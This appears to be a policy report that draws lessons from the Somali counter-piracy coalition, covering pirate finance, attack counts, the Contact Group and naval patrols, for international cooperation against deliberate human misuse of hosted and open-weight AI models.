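# What the Somali counter-piracy coalition teaches about containing AI misuse

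## Somali piracy, AI misuse and how to compare them

Somali piracy was a wave of ship hijackings in the Gulf of Aden and the western Indian Ocean. The first known case dates from April 2005. By 2010 pirates were capturing nearly one ship a week, and by 2013 they were capturing almost none. In the meantime navies, shipowners, insurers, courts and diplomats had all worked against them, with nobody in command of the whole effort. This report calls these participants "the coalition" for convenience.

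AI misuse shares some features with Somali piracy. Capable AI models are widely available, the people who would use them for crime live in many countries, and no single authority governs them all. But the resemblance is loose and can mislead, because piracy is a physical business that depends on boats, a coastline and months of waiting, and much of what the coalition did took advantage of those needs. Any comparison therefore has to begin with how piracy worked.

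### How pirates took a ship and sold it back

Somali pirates specialised in hijacking for ransom. They seized a ship with its crew and held both off the Somali coast until the owner or the insurer paid. They needed money to start. The World Bank's *Pirate Trails* (2013), a joint study with the UN Office on Drugs and Crime and Interpol, draws partly on interviews with more than thirty people who had taken part in piracy and describes three ways of raising the funds. Relatives might pool a gun, a ladder and no more than $300, usually without much success. More often, three to five investors formed a committee and each put $5,000 to $10,000 into an expedition that had two attack boats and cost about $30,000. A rich financier could also pay for everything himself and so keep control of the men at sea and on shore.

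The pirate leader spent the money on recruits, weapons, fuel, food and khat, a leaf that people in the region chew as a stimulant. *European Union Naval Force Somalia Operation Atalanta* (2012), a presentation by EU NAVFOR, describes a typical crew as ten to twelve armed men in an open whaler, with ladders, at least fifteen barrels of fuel and water, and two skiffs in tow. Skiffs are small, fast boats with powerful outboard engines and a short range. To attack ships further out, the crew would capture a dhow, a traditional trading or fishing vessel, and use it as a mothership, keeping its sailors aboard as hostages. Attacks reached 165 nautical miles from the coast in 2005 and more than 1,500 from 2010 onwards.

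From the mothership, the pirates looked for a valuable, poorly protected merchant ship. Four to six men in each skiff came alongside, put up a ladder and climbed. If they gained control, they sailed the ship back to Somalia. *Somali Pirates Are Back — But the Coalition That Beat Them Isn’t Coming* (Lefevre, 2026) reports that they most often went to Puntland, the largely self-governing region in the north-east.

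Once the ship was anchored, a second militia took over guarding it. Cooks fed the hostages and their guards, and shopkeepers sold khat, alcohol and phone credit on account, with up to 100 percent interest due when the ransom came. All this required permission from whoever controlled the shore. The World Bank's *The Pirates of Somalia* (2013), a companion study of the economics, describes pirates paying or coercing officials, businessmen, clan elders and militia leaders for access to the coast. At the port of Xarardheere, the Islamist insurgent group al-Shabaab took 20 percent of each ransom.

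Meanwhile a negotiator who spoke English assessed the ship and bargained with the owner's side, which London law firms often advised. Talks took months and sometimes more than a year, and the longest captivity on record by early 2013 was 1,178 days. Payment came in cash. The law firms interviewed for *Pirate Trails* could not recall a ransom paid by wire, and pirates brought people on board with machines to detect forged notes.

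In most joint ventures the investors together took about 30 percent of the ransom, while a sole financier might keep 50 to 75 percent. A man who had gone to sea received a flat fee of $30,000 to $75,000, or 1 to 2.5 percent of a $3 million ransom, plus a bonus if he had been the first to board. He had to pay his khat bill and any fines from this, such as $5,000 for falling asleep on watch. One former pirate told World Bank interviewers that from a $2.5 million ransom his investor got roughly $800,000 and he got $40,000. He spent $10,000 on a car and lent $20,000 to a friend for another expedition, which failed. Many men had so little left after their debts that they went back to sea.

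EU NAVFOR divides a pirate operation into nine steps, from raising finance ashore to sharing out the ransom, and separates the steps at which warships could intervene from those that called for other means. The steps on land depended a good deal on conditions in Somalia. *Learning from Piracy* (Bueger, 2015) lists five conditions under which piracy takes hold: geography, weak law enforcement, general insecurity at sea, economic dislocation and local acceptance. Somalia met all of them. More than 20,000 ships a year passed through the Gulf of Aden, beside a long coast with remote villages. A private contractor that came to train Puntland's coastguard had taught young men to board ships and navigate by satellite. Pirates also presented themselves as defenders of Somali waters against foreign trawlers, which helped them recruit and kept villages on their side. Bueger adds that these conditions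 were not enough to produce an industry without entrepreneurs, such as Mohamed Abdi Hassan, alias Afweyne, who worked out the business plan.

### How large the problem was

Counts of Somali pirate attacks in 2011, the worst year, range from 147 to 243. The International Maritime Bureau, an arm of the International Chamber of Commerce that collects reports from ships, counted 237, including 28 hijackings (Claims Journal, 2012). EU NAVFOR counted 176 (151 attacks and 25 captured ships). NATO's shipping centre counted 147, according to gCaptain's *Somali Pirates Are Having a Bad Year* (2012). *The Pirates of Somalia*, which used the Bureau's data, gives 243.

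Much of the gap comes from what each body was counting. Twyman-Ghoshal and Pierce's *The Changing nature of Contemporary Maritime Piracy* explains that the Bureau includes any boarding or attempted boarding by people who seem ready to use force, whereas the law of the sea limits piracy to attacks by one ship on another, for private ends, on the high seas. The Bureau also counts dhows and fishing boats that pirates hold for only a few hours. ICC's *Piracy attacks in East and West Africa dominate world report* shows that it asks captains to report suspicious incidents too. EU NAVFOR listed such incidents separately, with 166 for 2011, according to Bruxelles2's *0 boat hacked off Somalia in 2013. Hope it lasts!* (2013). Adding all of them to the EU figure would give 342, far more than the Bureau's total, so suspicious incidents can explain only part of the difference.

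The sources also differ. The Bureau gets reports from captains and owners, while the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, also gathers figures from the states where ships are registered and from regional centres (Asariotis, Benamara and colleagues, 2014, *Maritime Piracy, Part I*). Every total probably leaves out many attacks. The Bureau has estimated that 40 to 60 percent of attacks worldwide go unreported, partly because owners fear port delays and higher insurance costs.

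Some sources also give a count of 212 for 2011, including an article by the security scholar Jakobsen in The Conversation. *The Economic Cost of Piracy* (2012), a study from the American non-profit One Earth Future Foundation, gives 212 for 2010 and 237 for 2011, so the lower number may be the 2010 count attributed to the wrong year.

In January 2011 pirates held 32 ships and 736 hostages at once, according to EU NAVFOR figures cited in gCaptain's *The Spread (and Retreat) of Somali Piracy 2009-2013*. Lefevre, a French Navy intelligence officer who briefed the commander at NATO's maritime headquarters near London in those years, remembers alerts arriving almost daily. *The Pirates of Somalia* estimates that pirates captured up to 3,741 seafarers from 125 countries. Between 82 and 97 of them died in the attacks, in captivity or during rescues.

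*Pirate Trails* estimates that ransoms totaled $339 million to $413 million between April 2005 and December 2012. The World Bank counts 179 ships hijacked in the same period.

| | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijackings | 50 | 31 | 15 |
| Ships still in pirate hands at year's end | 28 | 7 | 4 |
| Average ransom | $3.67 million | $5.04 million | just over $4 million |
| Total ransoms | $84–90 million | $151–156 million | $36–40 million |

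Somali pirates' ransom income peaked in 2011, although hijackings had already dropped by more than a third. The pirates had started the year with many captured ships, which they ransomed at rising prices. Anyone who judged the counter-piracy campaign by that year's ransom income would have thought it was failing.

Estimates of what piracy cost everyone else differ by a factor of almost three. The One Earth Future Foundation added up spending by shipowners and governments, such as on guards and insurance. Its total for 2011 was $6.6 to $6.9 billion, with industry bearing over 80 percent, according to gCaptain's *By the Numbers* (2012). Its estimate for 2012 was $5.7 to $6.1 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Cost of Somali Piracy Fell 13% in 2012*, but in *Calculating the Cost of Piracy* the lead author attributed part of the decline to changes in method.

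The World Bank instead estimated how much trade was lost. It compared trade between countries whose shortest sea route to each other crosses the Arabian Sea with trade between countries that use other routes. The value of yearly trade between the affected pairs fell by 7.4 percent relative to the others, about the effect of an extra 1.1 percent tax on the cargo, which the Bank translated into a loss of $18 billion a year. Unlike a sum of bills, this method includes shipments that never sailed, but its accuracy depends on how well it removes everything else that affected those routes in the same years. On either estimate, the pirates' income, about $53 million a year on average, was tiny compared with the damage.

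After 2012 the hijackings nearly disappeared. Jakobsen counts two hijacked ships between 2013 and 2023. Bruxelles2 reported in autumn 2013 that EU NAVFOR had counted four attacks and no captures that year. The Bureau still listed two hijackings, because it included a fishing boat that was freed the same day and an Indian dhow that the pirates soon abandoned. The near-disappearance therefore applies to merchant ships. Bueger suspected that attacks on small local boats continued out of international sight. By July 2026 pirates were again holding three merchant vessels.

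### Who belonged to the coalition

Three multinational naval forces patrolled the region: the EU's Operation Atalanta, launched in 2008, NATO's Operation Ocean Shield, and Combined Task Force 151, part of a US-led naval partnership. China, India, Japan, Russia and others sent warships under their own command, and more than forty countries took part in military operations. The commercial participants were shipowners, private firms that supplied armed guards, the International Maritime Bureau, and insurers, whose Joint War Committee in London declared the waters off Somalia a war zone. The UN Security Council passed thirteen resolutions in support between 2008 and early 2013, and the International Maritime Organization, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime and Interpol ran their own programmes. Kenya and the Seychelles imprisoned captured pirates. Somali authorities let foreign forces act in their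 waters and on land. From January 2009, an informal diplomatic forum, the Contact Group on Piracy off the Coast of Somalia, brought together some sixty countries and twenty international organisations.

### What AI misuse is, and how dangerous

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI model by a person or group to cause harm, for example to commit fraud, break into a network, extort money or work on a weapon. The definition excludes accidents and unintended harm caused by a model's own faulty behaviour. Those are serious problems, but piracy offers few lessons about them because it is always deliberate.

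People can use AI models in two ways, and the difference between them matters more than any other in the comparison with piracy. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, so the provider can see what users ask and can cut them off. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, which are the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves, and run the model on their own or rented computers. The developer cannot see what they do with it and cannot take it back.

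How much a model helps an offender probably depends on the kind of harm. Fraud and network intrusion happen on computers, so a model can do part of the work by writing the messages or the code. Making a biological weapon also takes materials, equipment and hands-on skill.

Computer crime can also be cheaper to start than piracy. A two-skiff pirate expedition cost about $30,000. Someone who needs that much usually needs an investor, whom police can look for. A fraudster with a laptop and access to a model may not need anyone else.

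*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a direct test of whether AI helps novices do laboratory biology. In a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. This is evidence against the assumption that a model's knowledge turns directly into laboratory skill, but newer models might help more, and a trial of that size could miss a modest effect. A measure that is urgent against network intrusion might therefore be premature against amateur biology, or might become urgent there within a model generation or two.

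### The transfer test

The lessons that scholars have drawn from the Somali campaign concern the sea and diplomacy. Bueger draws his for the governance of maritime security. Jakobsen sets Somalia beside piracy in the Gulf of Guinea and the recent coups in west Africa, and concludes that the success will be hard to repeat because so many interests rarely line up. Neither takes up AI, so a comparison with AI misuse needs a method of its own. The transfer test puts four questions to each measure that the coalition took:

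1. Did the measure act on a place, a target, an offender or money?
2. What condition at sea made it work?
3. Does that condition hold for hosted models?
4. Does it hold for open-weight models?

Hijacking for ransom could be countered by acting on the waters where it happened, the ships, the pirates, or the ransom and the funds behind the hijackings. Some measures are hard to sort this way because they work indirectly. Criminologists use the term super controller for a body that gives others a reason to prevent crime. A licensing authority, for example, can close a bar, so the owner throws out violent drinkers. An insurer that charged less for guarded ships would likewise give shipowners a reason to hire guards. Such measures can be sorted by which of the four the pressure finally reaches.

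Quick comparisons between Somali piracy and AI misuse tend to overlook how visible a captured ship was. It lay off the Somali coast for months while negotiators haggled, and it was far too big to hide. Any measure that depended on knowing where the ship was would fail against a criminal who copies a company's files and threatens to publish them, however well it had worked off Puntland. The ransom carries over much better, because an extortionist with stolen files still has to make a demand, and somebody still has to decide whether to pay.

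Hosted and open-weight models get separate answers because only the provider of a hosted model is present at every use. No navy had that advantage against pirates. In May 2012 Operation Atalanta had nine warships and five patrol aircraft for two million square nautical miles, so most attacks took place where no warship could see them. Some measures might therefore work better against misuse of hosted models than they did against piracy. The developer of an open-weight model loses this advantage once it releases the weights.

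A measure that works only for hosted models may also push offenders elsewhere. This is displacement, in which offenders move to another place, target or method when the one they were using is protected. Somali piracy is a probable case. Twyman-Ghoshal and Pierce compiled a database of 3,999 piracy incidents worldwide between 2001 and 2010. At the start of the decade, more than 71 percent took place within twelve nautical miles of a coast and fewer than 8 percent on the open sea. By the end, 37 percent took place within that distance and 44 percent on the open sea, and Somali pirates accounted for the change. Twyman-Ghoshal and Pierce think the pirates were probably moving away from the warships and following merchant ships that had been advised to keep clear of the Somali coast. The pirates were also gaining money and motherships in those years, which would have taken them further out in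 any case.

In AI misuse, the obvious form of displacement is a fraudster who loses access to a hosted model and downloads an open-weight one the same afternoon. How much the ban hinders him depends on how much worse the replacement is for his purpose. If it is nearly as good, the ban does little except stop the provider from seeing what he does.

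## The Contact Group and coordination without a single authority

By late 2008 several navies were already protecting ships off Somalia, and governments could see that warships alone would not solve the problem. According to USCG Proceedings, a US Coast Guard journal, the United States and other countries therefore pressed for a wider forum. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1851* (2008), which passed unanimously on 16 December, encouraged all states and regional organisations fighting Somali piracy to set up a common point of contact, but did not specify who should run it.

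The Contact Group on Piracy off the Coast of Somalia (CGPCS) first met in New York on 14 January 2009. Mark Kimmitt, a US assistant secretary of state, was to chair the meeting, according to *Policy Statement* (2009), a notice from the US military's Africa Command (AFRICOM). Twenty-four governments attended, including those of China, Russia, India, Egypt, Yemen and Somalia, along with the African Union, the EU, NATO, the UN Secretariat and the International Maritime Organization.

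The group met at UN headquarters and reported to the Security Council, but it was not a UN body. Donna Hopkins, an American diplomat who later chaired it, said the founders kept it outside the UN system to make it inclusive, apolitical and flexible. Bueger's SafeSeas commentary *What Future for the Contact Group on Somali Piracy* describes the group's legal position as ambiguous, because it drew much of its legitimacy from the resolution while ignoring UN procedure. In 2016 delegates were still arguing over whether they could change its remit without asking the Council.

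### How the group worked

The group's founding statement, *Contact Group on Piracy off the Coast of Somalia* (CGPCS, 2009), offered a seat to any country or international organisation that made a tangible contribution against piracy, and to any country that piracy significantly affected. By 2013 the group had 70 member states and 19 international organisations, according to *Counter-Piracy, Communities of Practice and New Security Alignments* (Bueger, 2013). Representatives of Puntland, whose coast the pirates relied on, and of its self-governing neighbour Somaliland also attended meetings, though they could not have sat as members of a UN body.

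Most of the work took place in working groups, which any member could join.

| Working group | Led by | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | United Kingdom | Naval coordination and information sharing |
| 2 | Denmark | Law and prosecution |
| 3 | United States | Merchant ships' awareness and self-protection |
| 4 | Egypt | Diplomacy and public information |
| 5 (from 2011) | Italy | Pirate finance |

The Contact Group was slow to set up a separate group on pirate finance. Its founders had listed tracking pirate money among their six concerns, but at first they only asked other international bodies to look into it.

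The full membership met in plenary, usually twice a year, under a rotating chair. Norway held the chair in January 2010 and India in December 2012. The group had no charter or terms of reference. The founders had planned a small secretariat, but in 2013 Bueger found no secretariat, only a website.

Shipping associations attended as observers. They did not need the group's permission to act, and they worked with naval liaison officers in London to write the industry's guidance on protecting ships. Diplomats in the Contact Group called that process a "London-based black box", according to Bueger (2017). The group discussed and endorsed the guidance. Shipping had an advantage as a negotiating partner because a few associations could speak for most of the world's merchant fleet. Sixteen associations supported the 2011 edition of the guidance.

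The group's conclusions were not binding. The plenary agreed its communiqués by consensus, and members then chose whether to act, using their own authority and money. Contributions to a trust fund for trials and other projects were also voluntary. By the start of 2010, Norway had pledged €0.5 million and Japan about $0.5 million. Bueger sees a mild form of accountability in the meetings, because members had to report regularly on what they had done and explain to the others what they had not done.

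*Vulnerability without capabilities* (Smed and Wivel, 2017) shows how a chair could produce agreement under these conditions. It draws on interviews with 19 Danish, European and American participants about Denmark's role, so much of its account comes from people who had reason to be proud of the outcome. In 2009 Malaysia and Indonesia were holding up a shared definition of piracy in the legal working group. They feared that permission to use force in Somali waters would lead to similar proposals for the Indonesian archipelago. The Danish chairman, Thomas Winkler, invited Douglas Guilfoyle, a legal scholar at University College London, to write a paper setting out the basis for prosecuting pirates. Winkler then asked several delegations that liked the paper to speak first in the discussion. American delegates later told Guilfoyle that they could have written the paper themselves, but he had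 saved them about a year and a half.

Winkler also tested proposals first on a smaller group, the "friends of the chair". The Nairobi office of the UN Office on Drugs and Crime drafted agreements for handing over suspects, Denmark commented on them, and the drafts then went to the full working group. Alan Cole, who ran the office's counter-piracy programme, recalled that once Denmark and his office had approved a text, "nobody else said a word".

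These methods could also shut down a question that others wanted to keep open. France, Germany and Russia had asked for an international piracy court, which Denmark thought would be slow and expensive. In January 2011 a UN special adviser proposed a special court outside Somalia, and the Security Council asked for more detail. The legal working group stopped having substantial discussions of any option except trials in national courts, and within about two years the Council had dropped the idea. Cole also described how Denmark used its reputation to avoid reopening arguments with UN and EU agencies about human rights at sea and the treatment of juvenile pirates. Somali suspects had no seat in the Contact Group. SafeSeas' *The New Public Face of the Contact Group* describes a general weakness of informal forums: outsiders struggle to find out what members have decided, which matters most when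 the decisions affect people without a seat.

### What became of it

The group shrank as the hijackings stopped. In 2014 its members cut the working groups from five to three and the plenaries from two a year to one. By 2019 two working groups formally remained. *Towards a Maritime Security Architecture for the Western Indian Ocean* (Bueger, Larsen and Schätzlein, 2019), a review written for the plenary, judged that both were dormant or had done their job. By then the region had nineteen bodies, agreements and programmes concerned with piracy, including the group itself. The review advised the members to keep the group focused on piracy and to maintain an up-to-date contact list, so that it could mobilise quickly in a crisis.

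In January 2022 the Contact Group's members widened its remit to include trafficking in drugs, arms, wildlife and people, according to CGPCS's *Twenty-Fourth Plenary Session* (2022). They renamed it the Contact Group on Illicit Maritime Activities in the Western Indian Ocean (CGIMA) and decided to do without working groups. *Beyond piracy*, from the Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation, calls the new name a diplomatic compromise that members could interpret in several ways. The plenary also invited Somalia to rejoin, so the country at the centre of the problem was no longer taking part.

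The group still meets. Kenya passed the chair to Seychelles, whose selection at an online meeting was reported in *Seychelles is new chair of Contact Group on Illicit Maritime Activities* (Bonnelame, 2024). In October 2025 members met in Bahrain alongside SHADE, a regular meeting where navies and the shipping industry coordinate (CGIMA, *1st Strategic Consultative Meeting*, 2025). More than 130 people from 16 countries and 26 organisations attended the July 2026 plenary in Mauritius, in person or online, and CGIMA's *Sécurité maritime* (2026) still lists the United States, China, Russia and India among the participants.

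The group has kept meeting, but Bueger (2026) writes in *Plenary of the Contact Group on Illicit Maritime Activities (CGIMA)* that it did not respond to the recent return of piracy. It failed in the emergency role that he and his fellow reviewers had hoped to preserve. Bueger has studied and advised the group for years and wants it to succeed, so his criticism is harder to dismiss.

### Why free-riding was likely

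Free-riding means enjoying a benefit that others provide. Naval patrols encourage free-riding because they make a shipping lane safer for every ship that uses it, including ships from countries that sent no patrol. Economists call such a benefit a public good.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patrol costs 10 units and makes the sea safer by an amount worth 3 units to each of twenty trading countries. The patrol is worth 60 units in total, but the country that sends it gets back only 3 and loses 7. If every government considers only its own gains and losses, nobody sends a ship. A country gains from sending one only if its own share of the benefit exceeds the cost. Denmark may have been close to that position, since Danish companies controlled about a tenth of world shipping and had around 100 merchant vessels off the Horn of Africa at any time.

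Countries and shipowners had alternatives to joint patrols. A warship can escort its own country's merchant vessels and leave the rest, and armed guards protect the ship that carries them. These forms of protection largely exclude people who do not pay, so countries and shipowners had some reason to buy them whatever others did. It was harder to persuade governments to protect one another's ships. Smed and Wivel found that in 2008 many states saw piracy as a national problem and thought each country should protect vessels under its own flag.

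### Why so many countries paid

*Success defying all expectations* (Jakobsen and Henningsen, 2024) seeks to explain why limited force worked against the pirates even though it was expensive and the incentive to free-ride was high. It stresses great-power leadership and support at the international, regional and local levels, as well as military superiority and its restrained use. In The Conversation, Jakobsen gives three reasons why free-riding stayed low: the pirates attacked the ships of every major power, the United States built a forum suited to the task, and Somali authorities cooperated.

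Pirates were attacking ships from all five permanent members of the Security Council and from all the major shipping companies. Jakobsen argues that this led France to take the lead in military action and brought in China and Russia. The EU and NATO then added pressure, since allies would notice if a member stayed away. Eighteen member states contributed ships.

The fact that piracy hurt many countries explains why they spent money fighting it better than why they cooperated, since a government can fight pirates hard and still prefer to do it separately. A Danish officer, Per Bigum Christensen, took command in 2008 of Task Force 150, a multinational unit under US leadership that mostly looked for smugglers and terrorists. He told Smed and Wivel that it took months to persuade the American headquarters to give piracy more attention. The United States had more than 270,000 troops committed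 to other wars and regarded piracy as an annoyance. By November France was threatening to reduce its contribution to the force, or to leave, if the focus on piracy continued. According to Christensen, the French knew that piracy was a big problem but wanted each nation to handle it under national orders. This is one commander's recollection, but it fits with Jakobsen's description of France as an early leader against the pirates.

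The timing also fits the United States poorly. Somali pirates first captured a US-flagged cargo ship, the Maersk Alabama, in April 2009, three months after Washington convened the Contact Group. American officials had other reasons to act. Some analysts feared that terrorists would make use of piracy, and food aid was at risk. About 80 percent of the aid reaching Somalia travelled by sea, and by mid-2007 half of the World Food Programme's shipping contractors were refusing to sail without a naval escort.

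Jakobsen says that the United States handpicked the working groups' leaders so that each group included the states and private bodies whose help it needed. The Danish case supports him. Washington asked Denmark to lead the legal work in December 2008, before the Contact Group had formally met. Winkler thought Denmark's size helped, because few countries suspected it of having a secret agenda: "We are not big enough." Cole agreed that his UN office could not have worked so closely with the United States or Britain without other states objecting. Denmark also had money and ships to back its proposals. It gave $5.1 million to the UN office's counter-piracy programme between 2009 and 2014, and by June 2011 its vessels had spent 27 months on counter-piracy operations.

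Still, the forum cannot explain the first naval deployments, because the EU and NATO operations had begun before it existed. It probably mattered more afterwards. China at first escorted its own ships in convoys. The United Nations' *Press Conference on Work of Contact Group on Piracy off Somali Coast* (2010) reports that the group discussed cooperation with China for a long time, that naval officers worked out the details through SHADE, and that in January 2010 the plenary adopted an arrangement for China and the Western navies to work together in the transit corridor. The arrangement was open to any other country that patrolled there. This is the clearest case of the forum helping countries move from protecting their own ships to protecting shipping together.

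In December 2008 Somalia's transitional government asked foreign states to take all necessary measures against people using its territory for piracy. The Security Council then allowed cooperating states to act inside Somalia for twelve months. The Council specified in the resolution that the permission rested on Somali consent, applied only to Somalia and set no precedent in customary law. This wording would have mattered to governments that, like Indonesia, worried about their own waters.

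The transitional government could not have enforced the permission it gave because, according to the resolution, it lacked the capacity to patrol its waters or prosecute pirates. Its consent made foreign action easier legally and politically but did not add much force. Jakobsen also credits Somali authorities, federal and regional, with helping to build and run donor-funded prisons for convicted pirates. That was a more practical contribution, and it spared the coalition the much larger job of rebuilding the Somali state.

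Jakobsen also finds local cooperation lacking in the Gulf of Guinea, which is one reason he and Henningsen doubt that the success can be repeated. Tardy, in *Fighting Piracy off the Coast of Somalia*, a summary of an EU Institute for Security Studies volume, likewise thinks the model is unlikely to suit every crisis. Bueger was more hopeful in his SafeSeas commentary, where he called the Contact Group a working tool that could be used for other global problems. Events since then favour the sceptics. Pirates returned to the same waters, and a successor to the group, with many of the same members, did little. In his July 2026 assessment, Bueger notes that navies are now more focused on other challenges. An informal forum can organise governments that already want to act, but this one could not give them a reason to act.

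### The nearest equivalents for AI misuse

The Contact Group helped other bodies act on places, targets, offenders and money rather than acting itself, and in time it had a working group for each. At sea, it depended on every great power being among the victims and on a local government that agreed to outside help. It also benefited because countries that contributed nothing did little harm. If Norway patrolled and its neighbour did not, the shipping lane was still safer than before.

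Missing participants matter more in containing AI misuse than they did off Somalia. If five providers of hosted models turn an offender away, the offender can move to a sixth, so a developer that stays out of a common effort can undo part of it. A country could not undo part of the naval patrols' work merely by staying out.

Governments also have different motives in the AI case. No great power wanted Somali pirates to succeed, but Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, told a US congressional committee that attackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used advanced AI agents in their operations. Governments may share an interest in stopping fraud or a biological weapons attack, but they are less likely to share information about intrusions that some of them are carrying out.

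**The US-China channel.** After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. When the two presidents met again in November, Donald Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The channel connects the two countries whose participation matters most, since most leading AI developers are American or Chinese. It could carry a warning quickly, much as naval officers off Somalia could contact one another without going through diplomats.

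But it connects only two governments, and the Contact Group was useful largely because it included everyone else too. A developer that noticed a dangerous user would have to go through its own government, as would an insurer or a hospital. Europe, India and other places where offenders and victims live have no direct part in it. It also has no small, rich and unthreatening country in the chair to do what Denmark did.

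**The International Counter Ransomware Initiative.** Ransomware locks up a victim's files, and its users demand payment for restoring them or for not publishing stolen copies. The United States convened the initiative in October 2021 with more than thirty countries and the EU, and by its 2024 summit it had 68 members. As in the Contact Group, different countries initially led on different subjects: India and Lithuania on resilience, Australia on disrupting the gangs, Britain and Singapore on the flow of ransom money through cryptocurrency, and Germany on diplomacy. In 2023 most members endorsed a statement that bodies under their national governments should not pay ransoms. This is a promise about their own conduct with no penalty for breaking it, much like a Contact Group communiqué.

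Russia and China are not members of the initiative. Many ransomware gangs have worked from Russia or its neighbours, so the initiative has no equivalent of Somalia's consent for foreign navies to act in its waters. Insurers have been consulted, and in 2024 several insurance bodies joined members in issuing guidance for organisations under attack. AI developers are not members, because only governments and international organisations can join. Their absence matters more now that, as Meserole told Congress, criminals with little skill have developed and sold ransomware written by AI.

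**The Frontier Model Forum.** The Forum is a non-profit whose six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed an agreement to share information that bears on the safety and security of the most advanced models. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, members can share information about weaknesses in their models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), and about people who try to steal or tamper with a model. They can also warn one another when a model shows a dangerous ability, for example in hacking or in work on chemical and biological weapons.

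The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* from February 2026 reports that members have used the agreement to exchange collections of jailbreaks, security weaknesses and improved safety procedures. They also drew on these exchanges to write guidance and build test sets for biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve either legitimate or harmful work. The update gives no figures for how many warnings members sent, how fast the recipients acted or how many offenders they stopped. The Contact Group could at least count hijackings, because a hijacked ship was hard to hide. The Forum's members may well have prevented harm, but outsiders cannot check whether they did.

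Free-riding is less of a problem for the Forum than for a naval patrol, because its members can withhold information from anyone who has not signed the agreement. Members also benefit directly from sharing, since a jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on another's. The drawback is that models from companies outside the agreement remain easier to abuse. The Forum plans to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other developers of advanced models.

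The law may limit how far this can go. Meserole, the Forum's executive director, asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may tell one another under antitrust and export-control law. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and export-control law restricts what American companies may pass to foreign ones. Export controls could make it risky to warn a Chinese developer about a weakness, even when both sides would benefit. The Contact Group's members faced political suspicion, but they could invite a Chinese admiral to a meeting about piracy without needing legal advice on what they said.

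He asked especially for guidance on distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Distillation has many legitimate uses, but when a developer does it on a large scale and against a provider's terms, the copy can gain many of the original's abilities without its safeguards. If the developer then releases the copy's weights, no provider can cut off access. The Forum's members have reportedly extended their information sharing to this kind of copying. Its published description still lists only weaknesses, threats and dangerous abilities, although an attempt to copy a model might count as a threat. Sharing could help because a company copying a model may spread its requests over many accounts and several providers, so that each provider sees only part of the pattern.

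The Forum's members include companies that have released open-weight models, such as Meta, but not the Chinese developers of the strongest open-weight models, some of whom American companies accuse of distillation. These developers would be the most valuable new participants and probably the hardest to admit. They would also have to take part early, because a warning about a jailbreak is most useful before a model's release. A provider can block a jailbreak on a hosted model the day it hears about it, but a developer that has released its weights can fix only the next version.

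Insurers and likely victims do not belong to the Forum either. Meserole said small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government are especially exposed, because attacks on them may become worthwhile once AI does more of the work. Shipowners could send a few associations to speak for them, but a rural water company, a hospital and a pensioner defrauded of her savings have no common association, and most potential victims do not yet know they are targets.

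## Naval patrols and the protected shipping lane

The Contact Group had no ships of its own. The warships off Somalia belonged to national navies, which either joined one of three multinational missions or operated independently. In 2010 more than 30 warships were usually in the region, four or five of them American, according to *Maritime Security* (2010), a review by GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

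### The missions and the independent navies

The EU launched Operation Atalanta in December 2008 and ran it from Northwood, a military headquarters near London. Its first duty was to get food aid into Somalia. In 2009 it escorted 49 ships carrying more than 300,000 tonnes for the World Food Programme, and pirates captured none of them, according to the House of Lords European Union Committee's *Combating Somali Piracy* (2010). The programme chartered small, old and slow vessels, so escorting them occupied warships for long periods. Putting a team of soldiers on board was more efficient, but some countries where the vessels were registered refused to allow it.

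In January 2009 the Combined Maritime Forces, the US-led partnership in Bahrain, created Combined Task Force 151 to deal only with piracy, and Task Force 150 went back to its other duties. NATO began Operation Ocean Shield that August. It patrolled much as the others did and also helped countries in the region build their own forces.

Three missions with similar tasks probably attracted more ships than a single command would have. Sarah Percy, a scholar of international relations, argues in Policy Forum (2015) that some governments would not have placed their navies under another country's orders. The missions also came to differ in useful ways. Major General Charlie Stickland, who commanded Atalanta in 2018, described three of its advantages in evidence for the House of Lords European Union Committee's *Brexit* (2018). Atalanta could hand suspects to the Seychelles for trial, it could enter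 Somali territorial waters, and it focused more on the open ocean east of Somalia. Countries that joined Task Force 151 mostly cared about the Gulf of Aden.

The navies that came under national command had their own motives. A Chinese transport official, Ju Chengzhi, recalled that several large shipping companies had asked Beijing for escorts in October 2008 because they could not stop sailing without breaking contracts and losing business to competitors. *Chinese Antipiracy Operations in the Gulf of Aden* (Erickson and Strange, 2013) quotes both Ju and Li Daguang, a professor at China's National Defence University, who thought the major powers had really come for the Indian Ocean's strategic position. A country could have both motives at once, and either would be enough reason to send warships.

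China's navy mainly ran escorts. By early 2015 it had accompanied about 6,000 merchant ships in more than 800 convoys, or seven to eight at a time, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *China's Global Maritime Presence*. The mission began with complaints from Chinese companies, but about half of the ships it protected were foreign-flagged.

### How the transit corridor worked

ICC's *Coalition warships set up Maritime Security Patrol area* (2008) records that the US naval command in Bahrain ordered the first patrol area in the Gulf of Aden in August 2008. Over the following months the navies developed it into a recommended lane for merchant ships, which a committee of the International Maritime Organization endorsed in July 2009.

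IMO's *Piracy and Armed Robbery Against Ships* (2009) describes the corridor as an eastbound and a westbound lane, each five nautical miles wide, with a gap of two miles between them. The corridor's coordinates give a length of about 490 nautical miles. Ships that had been spread across the gulf could thus sail in a strip that covered less than a tenth of its area.

A captain or owner first registered the voyage with the Maritime Security Centre – Horn of Africa, which Atalanta ran at Northwood. The ship also reported to a British office in Dubai and an American one in Bahrain, and then sent its position, course and speed daily at noon. All of this was voluntary. Staff at the centre rated each ship's risk by its speed, manoeuvrability, cargo, crew size and freeboard (the height of the deck above the water).

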